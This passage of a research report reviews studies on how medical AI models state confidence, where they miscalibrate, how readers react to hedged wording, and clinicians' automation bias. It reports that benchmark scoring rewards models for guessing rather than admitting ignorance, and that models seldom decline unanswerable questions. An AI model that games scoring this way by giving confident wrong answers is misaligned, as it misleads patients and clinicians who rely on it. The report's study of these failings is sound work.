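| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The more accurate models weren't always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, because it was overconfident. Calibration varied even more by specialty than by model. Average expected calibration error was 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently too confident. A developer building a tool for vaccination advice would miss that difference if they saw only an overall figure. These values are probably somewhat too high, because with 100 questions spread over several bins, chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. The difference between the top two models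 is too small to matter.

Older models were much worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025), GPT-4o's average confidence was 64% when it was right and 59% when it was wrong, and this was the widest gap of the 12 models. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports almost no correlation (at most 0.124) between stated certainty and accuracy for models of about the same age.

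Newer models aren't always overconfident. Tahermazandarani and colleagues found that GPT-5's average confidence on 500 MedMCQA questions was 81%, slightly below its accuracy of 83%. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question but had the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Developers therefore can't just lower every model's stated confidence by the same amount.

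Studies disagree about which method works best. Bentegeac and colleagues tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. For every model, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.87 against 0.51 to 0.70. For GPT-4o, 98% of the answers above the best probability cut-off were right, compared with 66% of those below it. A system could use such a cut-off to decide which answers a person should check, but GPT-4o's cut-off rounded to 100%, so even a slightly lower probability was a warning sign.

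*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested small models on questions about medical images. Sampling gave better-calibrated confidence than asking the model how sure it was, but required more computing, and no prompt wording consistently improved calibration. In the study by Ren and colleagues, however, the better method depended on the kind of case. With GPT-4.1, asking did better than sampling on two sets of doctor–patient conversations (AUROCs of 0.68 against 0.62, and 0.63 against 0.59), while sampling did slightly better on exam cases (0.67 against 0.64). Developers should therefore choose a method by testing on the kind of question their product will receive.

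Nearly all these results come from questions with one right answer, so they can't show what a confidence score means when a guideline accepts several options or the choice depends on the patient's values.

### When facts about the patient are missing

Confidence should fall when a question leaves out facts that could change the answer. Ren and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 between 1% and 100% of the information in 583 cases and asking for a diagnosis each time. Accuracy rose steadily as the models received more of the case.

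Across the six levels of information, GPT-4.1's average stated confidence rose with its accuracy, with a correlation of at least 0.98 for all three sets of cases. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a model whose confidence was 30 points too high at every level would have a perfect correlation. The averages also don't show how well stated confidence separated correct from incorrect diagnoses in individual cases, where its AUROC was no more than 0.68. GPT-4.1's confidence could show that short descriptions are riskier in general, but it could not reliably identify which diagnoses were wrong.

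Ren and colleagues point out that a diagnosis can be correct by luck. If someone mentions only stomach pain and fever, "food poisoning" may turn out to be right, but appendicitis would fit too. Their method, MedConf, looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed diagnosis and checks whether the patient's account supports, contradicts or fails to mention each one. The model then bases its confidence on these checks. MedConf raised AUROC by an average of 0.056 over the best existing method.

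They also used confidence scores to decide when a simulated doctor should stop asking questions. With token probabilities, the consultation ended after about 5 turns, and 24% of the diagnoses were right. When the model was asked for its confidence, 36% were right, but the consultation took 25 turns. MedConf also reached 36%, in 18 turns. A different cut-off would have changed these figures, but the token-probability result is a clear example of misplaced confidence causing a model to diagnose too early.

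In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed key facts from exam questions and added an option to decline. Human annotators judged that declining was right in 78% of the cases they reviewed, but the models declined in only 13% of those. When models declined, the annotators agreed 71% of the time, which Machcha and colleagues take as a sign that the models rarely declined without need. But declining at random would have been right 78% of the time, so these figures don't show that the models recognised which questions had become unanswerable. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 49 cases and seven refusals, which would make them very imprecise.

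Machcha and colleagues measured the models' uncertainty by the size of their conformal prediction sets. Offering the option to decline increased this uncertainty more than removing the facts did. Part of the increase may occur simply because an extra option allows a larger set.

In a similar-sounding but different experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues first added warnings that clinical details might be missing, without removing any. GPT-5's confidence fell only from 81% to 80% with the strongest warning. Its accuracy hardly changed either, so a well-calibrated model had no reason to lower its confidence, though the researchers treat this result as a failure.

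The researchers then replaced the correct option with "insufficient information." GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, but it chose the new option only 19% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 43% of the questions, compared with 19% for GPT-5. The questions still included all the facts about the patient, so "insufficient information" described the problem poorly, and "none of these" would have been a fairer test. The results are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a patient who forgets to mention an allergy.

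### Intervals around a number

When the answer is a number, a model can give an interval, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is between 10% and 13%". If the model is well calibrated, about 90% of such intervals contain the true value. This percentage is called the coverage.

Coverage alone is easy to cheat. An interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true rate and is useless. The Winkler score therefore penalises width as well as misses. For an interval from L to U with error rate α, it is

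(U − L) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance from the true value to the nearer end, if the value lies outside).

A lower score is better. Suppose a developer asks a model for a 90% interval for the 90-day death rate among patients in the BALANCE trial who received 7 days of antibiotics. The published figure is 14.5%. If the model answers "10% to 13%", the interval is 3 points wide and misses the published figure by 1.5 points. With α = 0.1, the score is 3 + (2/0.1) × 1.5 = 33. An interval of 9% to 17% would score 8, and one of 0% to 100% would score 100.

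*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) describes FermiEval, a benchmark built by a Stanford team to measure how often models' confidence intervals contain the true answer. It uses 1,000 estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Answers are powers of ten, so the model only has to get the order of magnitude right. Intervals that models stated with 99% confidence contained the true answer about 65% of the time.

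Asking GPT-4o-mini for a higher confidence level barely changed how often its intervals contained the correct answer. They contained it 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% confidence, 59% when they asked for 95%, and 64% when they asked for 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only part of the range of values it treats as possible, and so leaves out the extremes. The nearly constant coverage fits this theory, but the same result would appear if the model wrote intervals of about the same width whatever level was requested.

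FermiEval isn't a medical test, and the main models it tested were small and inexpensive, so its results don't provide an error rate for a current system that states the chance of a side effect. They do show that developers should check a model's "99%" before displaying it.

Conformal prediction can correct such intervals. For each calibration question, developers record how far the true value y lies outside the model's interval:

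s = max(L − y, y − U).

The score is negative if the value lies inside. They pick the threshold with the same rule as before and widen every new interval by the threshold at both ends. In the BALANCE example, suppose they have 19 other trials with known death rates, and the 18th smallest score is 2 points. The interval of 10% to 13% becomes 8% to 15%. It now contains 14.5%, and its Winkler score falls from 33 to 7.

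In FermiEval, this correction brought coverage close to the stated level for every model and reduced the Winkler score at the 99% level by more than half. Building intervals from token probabilities needed no calibration set but was less effective, raising GPT-4o-mini's coverage at the 99% level from 64% to 90%.

The correction widens all intervals equally, which is a problem in medicine because rates vary so much. Widening an interval by 2 percentage points may be reasonable for a death rate of 15%, but it is far too much for a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000. Developers would need to calibrate common and rare outcomes separately, or work with ratios.

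Even a corrected interval describes only how well the model recalls a published figure. Looking up the figure in the trial report would reduce the interval to a single number, 14.5%, but the trial's own margin of error would remain. Showing "8% to 15%" without explaining this could lead readers to mistake the model's imprecise recall for a finding about patients.

### Why a likely word is not a likely disease

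When a model assigns 80% to the word "pneumonia", that figure is the probability that the word comes next in the text, not the probability that the patient has pneumonia. The word's probability depends partly on what people choose to write about. Medical journals publish many reports of rare diseases because they are unusual, so these diseases can be more common in the training text than in a clinic. Synonyms such as "heart failure" and "CHF" also split the probability of a single condition.

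In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probability. They gave two open models the test results and vital signs of 660 hospital patients and asked about three conditions. Physicians had found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an irregular heartbeat in 16% and heart failure in 11%. The probabilities from the models' tokens always fell between 32% and 34%, and their average AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance at telling patients with a condition from those without it. Asking the models for a percentage did no better, with an AUROC of 0.51.

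An ordinary statistical classifier trained on the same patients' data did better on all three conditions. Both language models are old and fairly weak by current standards, and newer ones may give more sensible percentages. But a better model would still be predicting words, so developers would have to check its percentages against real patients' records before presenting them as risks.

A model's confidence in its answer, even when perfectly calibrated, can differ from the probability that the patient has the disease. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of sepsis and a 15% chance of each of four other conditions. A model could be 95% sure that sepsis is the most likely diagnosis, and be right. If the screen displays "Sepsis: 95%", a doctor could easily conclude that the patient almost certainly has it and stop looking for the other four.

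The same mistake is possible with a treatment's benefit. A model might be 99% sure that the hip fracture treatment in the GRADE example prevents fractures, but for the lower-risk group in that example, the treatment has only about a 0.3% chance of preventing a fracture that year. Someone deciding whether to take it needs to know the 0.3% figure, and the 99% could badly mislead them.

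## Wording the answer for clinicians and patients

A reply with the right range, the right grade of evidence and a well-calibrated confidence score can still mislead a reader who stops after the first sentence, or who takes "likely" to mean 40% when the model's estimate was 80%. Experiments on how people read uncertain statements give some guidance on wording, although few tested treatment advice.

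### What to include, and in what order

The following order suits a question on which a guideline panel accepts several options.

1. Start with what the panel has settled, such as that the patient needs antibiotics and must not stop before a certain day.
2. Give the whole range, with the guideline's publisher and year next to it.
3. Explain what would move a patient towards one end of the range, or outside it. If each end belongs to a different kind of patient or drug, say which.
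4. Offer a default if there are grounds for one. If the guideline does not make that choice itself, label the default as a judgement.
5. Ask for the missing fact that would narrow the answer most.
6. Say which symptoms mean that the person should seek care, and how quickly.

The answer to a settled question needs only the rule, its conditions, its source and any warning signs. If someone with pneumonia writes that they are struggling to breathe, the advice to get help should come before the number of days of treatment. If a missing fact, such as the bacterium in a bloodstream infection, could make the whole range unsafe, the model should ask about it before giving any number.

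The default needs the most care, because it can easily reintroduce false precision. It is justified if the guideline names a usual choice, if the facts in the question favour one end of the range, or if one option keeps the other open. For example, a patient who plans for 5 days of tablets can still extend to 7, but can't undo the extra two days after taking them. No default is justified when the choice depends on values, as it did for the newborn on the ventilator, or when the ends of the range apply to different patients, as with infected artificial hips and knees.

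### Turning "7 days" into a usable answer

Suppose a doctor is treating a 58-year-old at home for pneumonia. She asks the model how long to give amoxicillin, and it replies, "Treat for 7 days."

The guideline in this example, published in 2026 by the National Chest Society, is invented, as is the society, so its durations are illustrations, not advice. It allows 5 to 7 days of treatment for adults with non-severe pneumonia if they have had no fever for 48 hours before stopping. The recommendation is conditional, with moderate certainty that 5 and 7 days work about equally well. It does not cover people with weakened immune systems. A real system would have to use the current guideline for the patient's country, which may differ.

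Changing "7 days" to "5 to 7 days" removes the false precision but leaves the doctor with a choice and no way to make it. Adding the society's name and the year lets her check the edition. Adding the fever rule keeps her from stopping treatment by the calendar alone. She still has to write one number on the prescription, so she also needs a default. The clinician's version could then read:

> An adult with non-severe pneumonia needs 5 to 7 days of antibiotics, and should have had no fever for 48 hours before stopping (National Chest Society, 2026; conditional recommendation, moderate certainty). This range does not apply to immunosuppressed patients. A reasonable default is to prescribe 5 days and review on day 5. This is a judgement, as the guideline does not prefer 5 days to 7. Slow improvement favours 7 days, and side effects favour 5. A patient with new confusion, falling oxygen saturation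 or worsening breathlessness needs same-day hospital assessment.

A patient who has already started the tablets needs a different reply:

> Take your antibiotics for the number of days on your prescription, even if you feel better sooner. Most adults with pneumonia who are well enough to stay at home need 5 to 7 days, according to the National Chest Society's 2026 guideline. Five days probably works as well as seven for most people, but your prescriber may have a reason for choosing one, so ask before you stop early, for example if the tablets make you sick. If an illness or medicine weakens your immune system, check with your prescriber today, because you may need longer treatment. Call an ambulance if you struggle to breathe or become confused, or if your face or throat swells. Call your doctor the same day if your fever comes back or you are no better after three days.

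The two versions have different defaults. The doctor is choosing a duration, so the model offers her one. The patient's prescriber has already chosen one and may know something the patient has not mentioned, so the safest default is to follow the prescription. The patient's version also describes danger signs that a person can notice at home, and replaces the grade labels with the word "probably".

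Both replies are for cases where the model has read the guideline. If it could not open the 2026 edition, it should add a sentence such as "I could not check the current edition, so please confirm the number of days."

### How people read "likely" and "rare"

In GRADE wording, "probably" marks moderate certainty and doesn't stand for a percentage. Readers may still interpret it as one, and people attach very different percentages to such words. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of laypeople. The average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% in one study to 21% in another, and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. Individual readers must have differed more than these averages.

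The European Commission uses "rare" for side effects that affect between 0.01% and 0.1% of people taking a medicine. Across studies, laypeople took the word to mean 10% on average, which is at least a hundred times too high. A model that copies "rare" from a drug leaflet could frighten a patient away from a useful medicine without making any factual error. Adding the number, as in "rare, at most 1 in 1,000 people", would prevent this.

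Experts disagree about these words as well. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8%. This may be because even a 10% chance of an avalanche is alarming. Doctors could easily do the same with a dangerous disease, calling a 10% chance of a blood clot in the lung "likely" because it is high enough to act on.

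Defining the words helps only a little. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European food safety agency, describes experiments in which showing readers a table converting words to percentages made their interpretations only slightly more consistent. People also tended to read words for high probabilities as lower than intended and words for low probabilities as higher. *Verbal probabilities* is more encouraging, because its participants' readings of seven common phrases matched an official scale reasonably well, though less so for "likely" and "unlikely". Words seem good enough for ranking risks roughly, but not for weighing a 5% risk against a 20% one.

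Most patients want numbers. In Andreadis and colleagues' review, the majority preferred them, alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 groups asked about this. Doctors often leave numbers out. In one survey, family physicians used numbers or charts to describe heart risk in only 27% of visits. Patients who want numbers may not understand them, so it is best to give both words and numbers, as in "common, about 5 in 100 people".

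Any probability a model states has to come from a source. No guideline panel attaches a percentage to "moderate certainty", so a model that changed "5 days probably works as well" to "there is an 80% chance that 5 days works as well" would be making up the 80%.

### Whether a range costs trust

Developers may worry that a range will make their system look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with a total of 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, some participants read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

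The table shows pooled results from the four online experiments. Each value is the change from giving the figure alone, in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| What readers saw with the figure | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying the figure is uncertain | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

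Readers noticed the uncertainty in both formats, but the vague sentence reduced trust in the number nearly four times as much as the other format did. Some of that loss is reasonable, since people who learn that a figure is uncertain should rely on it less. The word "estimated" on its own had no detectable effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. On the BBC website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made it seem less certain, with no measurable loss of trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 10,519 people COVID-19 figures with or without a range. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the figures, but it did not affect trust in their source.

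One of the online experiments indirectly supports offering "5 days" as a default alongside "5 to 7 days". In that experiment, a range significantly lowered trust in the number only when it was given without a central figure. Readers may react differently to a default, however, because it is a choice between acceptable options rather than the best estimate of a fact.

In another of the experiments, people did not see a number as significantly more uncertain when its range was twice as wide. Readers of "5 to 7 days" may likewise have little sense of how uncertain the recommendation is, unless the reply includes the reasons for choosing 5 days or 7.

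Some people react badly to any range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier work, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants saw range estimates as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups about breast screening, a confidence interval on a graph confused women with less education and lowered their trust. A range of days is easier to act on than a confidence interval around a cure rate, so a reply to a patient can usually leave out the interval.

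### Nine models choosing from a list of words

Even if everyone understood "somewhat uncertain" the same way, a model would still have to use it at the right time. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on this. They simulated a program that predicts risks, such as a patient's chance of cancer. For each prediction, the models received 100 risk estimates, clustered either tightly or loosely around a most likely value. The models then chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

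The researchers repeated each prompt ten times to measure consistency. They also scored calibration from 0 to 1 by checking whether a model used stronger words for higher values and whether it used the whole list.

GPT-5.4 was the best model overall. It chose the same words every time and scored 0.96 for likelihood. Judged by the probabilities that experts attach to the phrases, its choices were off by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 24 to 41 for most of the other models. For uncertainty, it scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. All nine models mostly chose a few middling phrases, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", regardless of how tightly the estimates clustered.

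Some of this failure may be due to the test. Percentages have natural anchors at 0 and 100, but the models had no guidance on how much spread counts as "highly uncertain". The simulated predictions were also all fairly narrow, with standard deviations of at most about 7 percentage points, so a model could sensibly avoid "completely uncertain" throughout and lose marks for it. When the researchers scored the answers against the variance of the predictions instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its likelihood score. Most of the other models were small, so their results reveal little about leading systems.

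Telling the models the most likely value and how tightly the estimates clustered did not help, so the difficulty seems to be in choosing the word rather than in the arithmetic. Here too, a model could give the same answer every time and still be wrong. For the antibiotic answer, using a fixed rule to turn the panel's rating into a word, so that "moderate" always becomes "probably", is safer than letting the model choose.

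### How readers respond when an AI expresses doubt

An early experiment found that a short expression of doubt can make people more careful with an AI's answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. People got 64% right when the AI expressed no doubt, and 73% when some of its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". People without the AI got 74%, so the expressions of doubt roughly offset the harm from the AI's wrong answers.

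Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The participants' explanations suggest why, since 21% attributed first-person doubt to the system's own limits, compared with 7% for impersonal doubt. They more often took impersonal doubt to mean that the sources conflicted or the question was hard. A medical reply has to keep doubt about the model separate from doubt about the evidence, so first-person wording such as "I could not confirm this" suits uncertain recall, and impersonal wording such as "trials have not settled this" suits weak evidence.

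Expressing doubt also had drawbacks. People who saw first-person doubt were less willing to use the system again. With the impersonal wording, participants spent an average of 2.2 minutes on answers that expressed doubt and 1.8 minutes on those that didn't. That wording also lowered their accuracy from 95% to 83% when the AI was right. Kim and colleagues added doubt to right and wrong answers at random, so a system that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong should have smaller drawbacks.

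Small differences in phrasing can also affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 84% of the time when it began "I'm pretty confident it's", 52% of the time for "I'm pretty sure it's", and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Chance could therefore explain part of the gap between "confident" and "sure", but the gap between either of them and "not sure" is too large to be due to chance.

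People are poor at judging whether a model's answer is right from its ordinary explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely models' answers to exam and trivia questions were to be right. The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' standard explanations did worse, with AUROCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, and generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

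In one study, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. A long reply full of caveats could therefore be more persuasive than a short one, although the study didn't test whether adding caveats has this effect. This is a reason to keep the clinician's answer to a few lines.

Steyvers and colleagues also had models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they kept only the judgements in which the phrase happened to match the model's actual confidence, readers' confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely. But the readers' answers did not improve, because the readers knew too little about the subjects to find better ones. Many patients are in the same position, so a warning is of limited use to them unless it comes with a way to check the answer, such as a question to ask the pharmacist.

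More detailed displays of uncertainty have not worked better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 laypeople answers to eight medical questions, and four of the answers were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw doubtful words shaded red, and a control group saw no scores.

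Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scoring each step cut the share of answers for which people opened a link from 56% to 32%, perhaps because the diagram of scores felt like a check. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and Villavicencio and colleagues suspect the scores were often overconfident. Better scores might have helped, but the study gives developers no reason to expect that shading the words of an answer will make patients more cautious.

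### Automation bias in clinicians

Clinicians know more than patients and can overrule a bad answer, but they don't always. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

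The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so these figures can't be applied directly to clinical practice. But training doesn't seem to remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT answers containing deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those given access to error-free ones.

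Citing sources lets readers check an AI's answer, but the answer can still mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

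Physicians' final answers depended heavily on whether the sources seemed to support the AI. When the AI was right and a physician had been wrong, the physician switched to the right answer in 77% of cases if a source seemed supportive and in 34% if none did. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

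These last groups are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. Still, citing "National Chest Society, 2026" could make a wrong duration more convincing. The reply should therefore state which patients the recommendation covers and link to the exact passage, so a doctor can notice when it concerns a different infection. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

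Case-specific warnings may help clinicians more than they helped laypeople. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light generated by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). It is unclear from the trial which of these additions helped. A red light may be useful mainly to someone who can work out a better answer, which would explain the contrast with Villavicencio and colleagues' results.

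Real consultations may also differ from these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in clinics, where doctors with a chatbot's help wrote notes that were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors without it. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. The result is reassuring, but notes can look alike even if a few decisions changed, and the researchers did not plant errors to test whether doctors would catch them.

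### The case for one firm recommendation

A busy doctor has to prescribe a specific number of days, and "7 days" saves her a decision that hardly matters if 5 and 7 days both work. Long explanations may also go unread. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex and treat the output as simply right or wrong. An anxious patient may take "5 to 7 days" as a sign that nobody knows what they are doing. Kim and colleagues also found that expressions of doubt take up people's time, put them off the system and sometimes lead them to reject a right answer.

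For emergencies and settled questions, the reply should be one plain instruction. The arguments for a single instruction are weaker when a panel accepts a range of durations, because a labelled default also gives the doctor one number to prescribe. She has to read one more sentence, which tells her that she can depart from the default if the patient is slow to recover. If she reads only the first line of the clinician's version, she will still choose a duration that the guideline accepts.

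There is little evidence on whether stating uncertainty makes patients anxious. In their first experiment, van der Bles and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on people's mood, but the participants were reading about unemployment, tigers and global temperatures rather than their own health. A frightened patient might well react differently. The patient's version therefore starts with what to do and explains that both lengths probably work, so that the patient does not mistake the range for ignorance. None of these experiments compared a labelled default with a firm recommendation alone in real patients, so the evidence for the default is indirect.

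Readers tend to ignore general disclaimers. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that the major chatbots all warn users about mistakes, yet people often accept wrong answers without checking them. A useful caveat names a fact that could change what the reader does.

| General disclaimer | Specific hedge |
|---|---|
| "Everyone is different." | "If your immune system is weak, this range does not apply to you." |
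| "Always consult a professional." | "Ask your prescriber before you stop early." |
| "More research is needed." | "Five days probably works as well as seven." |
| "AI can make mistakes." | "I could not open the 2026 edition, so confirm the number of days." |

The sentences on the right are longer, but each takes only a few seconds to read, so limited time is a weak reason to prefer the disclaimers. Specific hedges lose their value if a model uses them everywhere. The benefit Steyvers and colleagues found came from matching the phrase to the model's confidence. If a model opens every reply with "I'm not sure", readers can't tell which answers to check.

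## Prompting, supplying and training a model to report uncertainty

A student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question usually guesses, because a guess might earn a mark and a blank won't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models give firm wrong answers for much the same reason. Developers can counter this, in roughly increasing order of cost, by instructing the model, giving it better material, specifying the form of its answers, letting it decline to answer, or retraining it.

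### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore earns more on average than declining to answer, so a model can maximize its expected score by never declining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

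Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so models keep guessing despite developers' efforts to stop it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first.

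The remedy they propose is to deduct points for errors and to tell the model how many. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the tester wants the model to have before it answers. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Answering therefore beats declining only when p is greater than t.

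If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70% it loses 0.2 points, and at exactly 75% it breaks even. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

In medicine, declining to answer can also do harm. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and declining earns a points, where a is negative if declining does harm. Answering then has the higher expected score when the probability p of being right is greater than (L + a)/(L + 1). If a wrong answer loses 3 points, changing the score for declining from 0 to −1 lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. Declining to advise someone with crushing chest pain can do so much harm that the model should send them to hospital even if it thinks a heart attack is fairly unlikely.

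### What the argument leaves unexplained

The incentive to guess is a good explanation for errors of recall, such as a made-up dose. Kalai and colleagues also show, in a simplified mathematical setting, that if 20% of the facts of some kind appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least about 20% of facts of that kind wrong after its first stage of training. A model is therefore more likely to misstate a rule from one hospital's protocol than the usual dose of a common painkiller, which appears on thousands of pages.

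False precision is a different problem. A model can assign a probability close to 1 that a test will mark "7 days" as right, so no penalty for errors, however large, would train it to mention 5 days.

A question in equipoise has no right answer for the model to be 60% sure of. But a tester can score "the evidence is insufficient" as correct, and the threshold then applies to the model's confidence in that statement. Epstein did this in his immunisation questions, but the models usually still gave a directive. Perhaps training on exams in which every question has an answer leads models to respond as if one always exists. Nobody has shown this, and the threshold argument doesn't depend on it. A value question, such as the newborn's treatment, has no answer key to score against.

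Kalai and colleagues acknowledge some of these gaps. Their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover hedges, omitted details or clarifying questions. The categories also don't account for context that the user left out, as when someone asks about phones, means landlines and gets an answer about mobiles.

### Instructions

An instruction takes minutes to write and works best when it names the property the developer wants, as it did in the endoscopy experiment. For questions about treatment duration, an instruction could read:

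> Name the guideline's publisher and year. If the panel accepts a range, give the whole range and say what would favour each end. Write "should" only for a strong recommendation. If the panel made no recommendation, say so and do not supply one. State a settled rule without a general disclaimer.

The last sentence matters because a model told only to be careful may hedge everything. Even a specific instruction can't supply knowledge the model lacks. For example, the models in Cherla and colleagues' study mostly missed the doubts about cancer drug trials, even when asked. A model told to follow a grade it has never seen may invent one.

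A prompt can also state the penalty for wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with the scoring rule written into each prompt. The models declined more often as the penalty rose. But with a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right. A model can evidently respond to a stated penalty and still misjudge whether its answer is likely enough to be right. The questions were about obscure facts rather than medicine, and newer models may do better.

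Lyu and colleagues built a more elaborate prompt from their principles for medical chatbots. Their tool has the model classify a question by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. It then fetches the matching principles, turns them into a checklist, and has the model revise its draft. This raised scores on difficult health conversations without further training, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds of revision. Each round adds delay and cost, and if a question is misclassified, the model revises its draft using the wrong checklist.

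### Retrieval that carries the grade

A typical search tool cuts documents into short passages and fetches the ones that most resemble the question. If a guideline prints its grades in a separate table, the model may receive "treat for 5 to 7 days" without "conditional recommendation, moderate certainty". The retrieved text then gives the model no basis for deciding how firmly to word the advice.

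Developers can avoid this by storing each recommendation as a single record with its exact text, the range and its conditions, the patients it covers, its strength, the certainty of evidence, the publisher, the country and the year. If the record also notes any later edition, software can remove superseded advice before it reaches the model. If two panels disagree, the software can fetch both records. A panel's decision not to recommend anything also needs a record, because otherwise the search will return the nearest recommendation, which may be for other patients.

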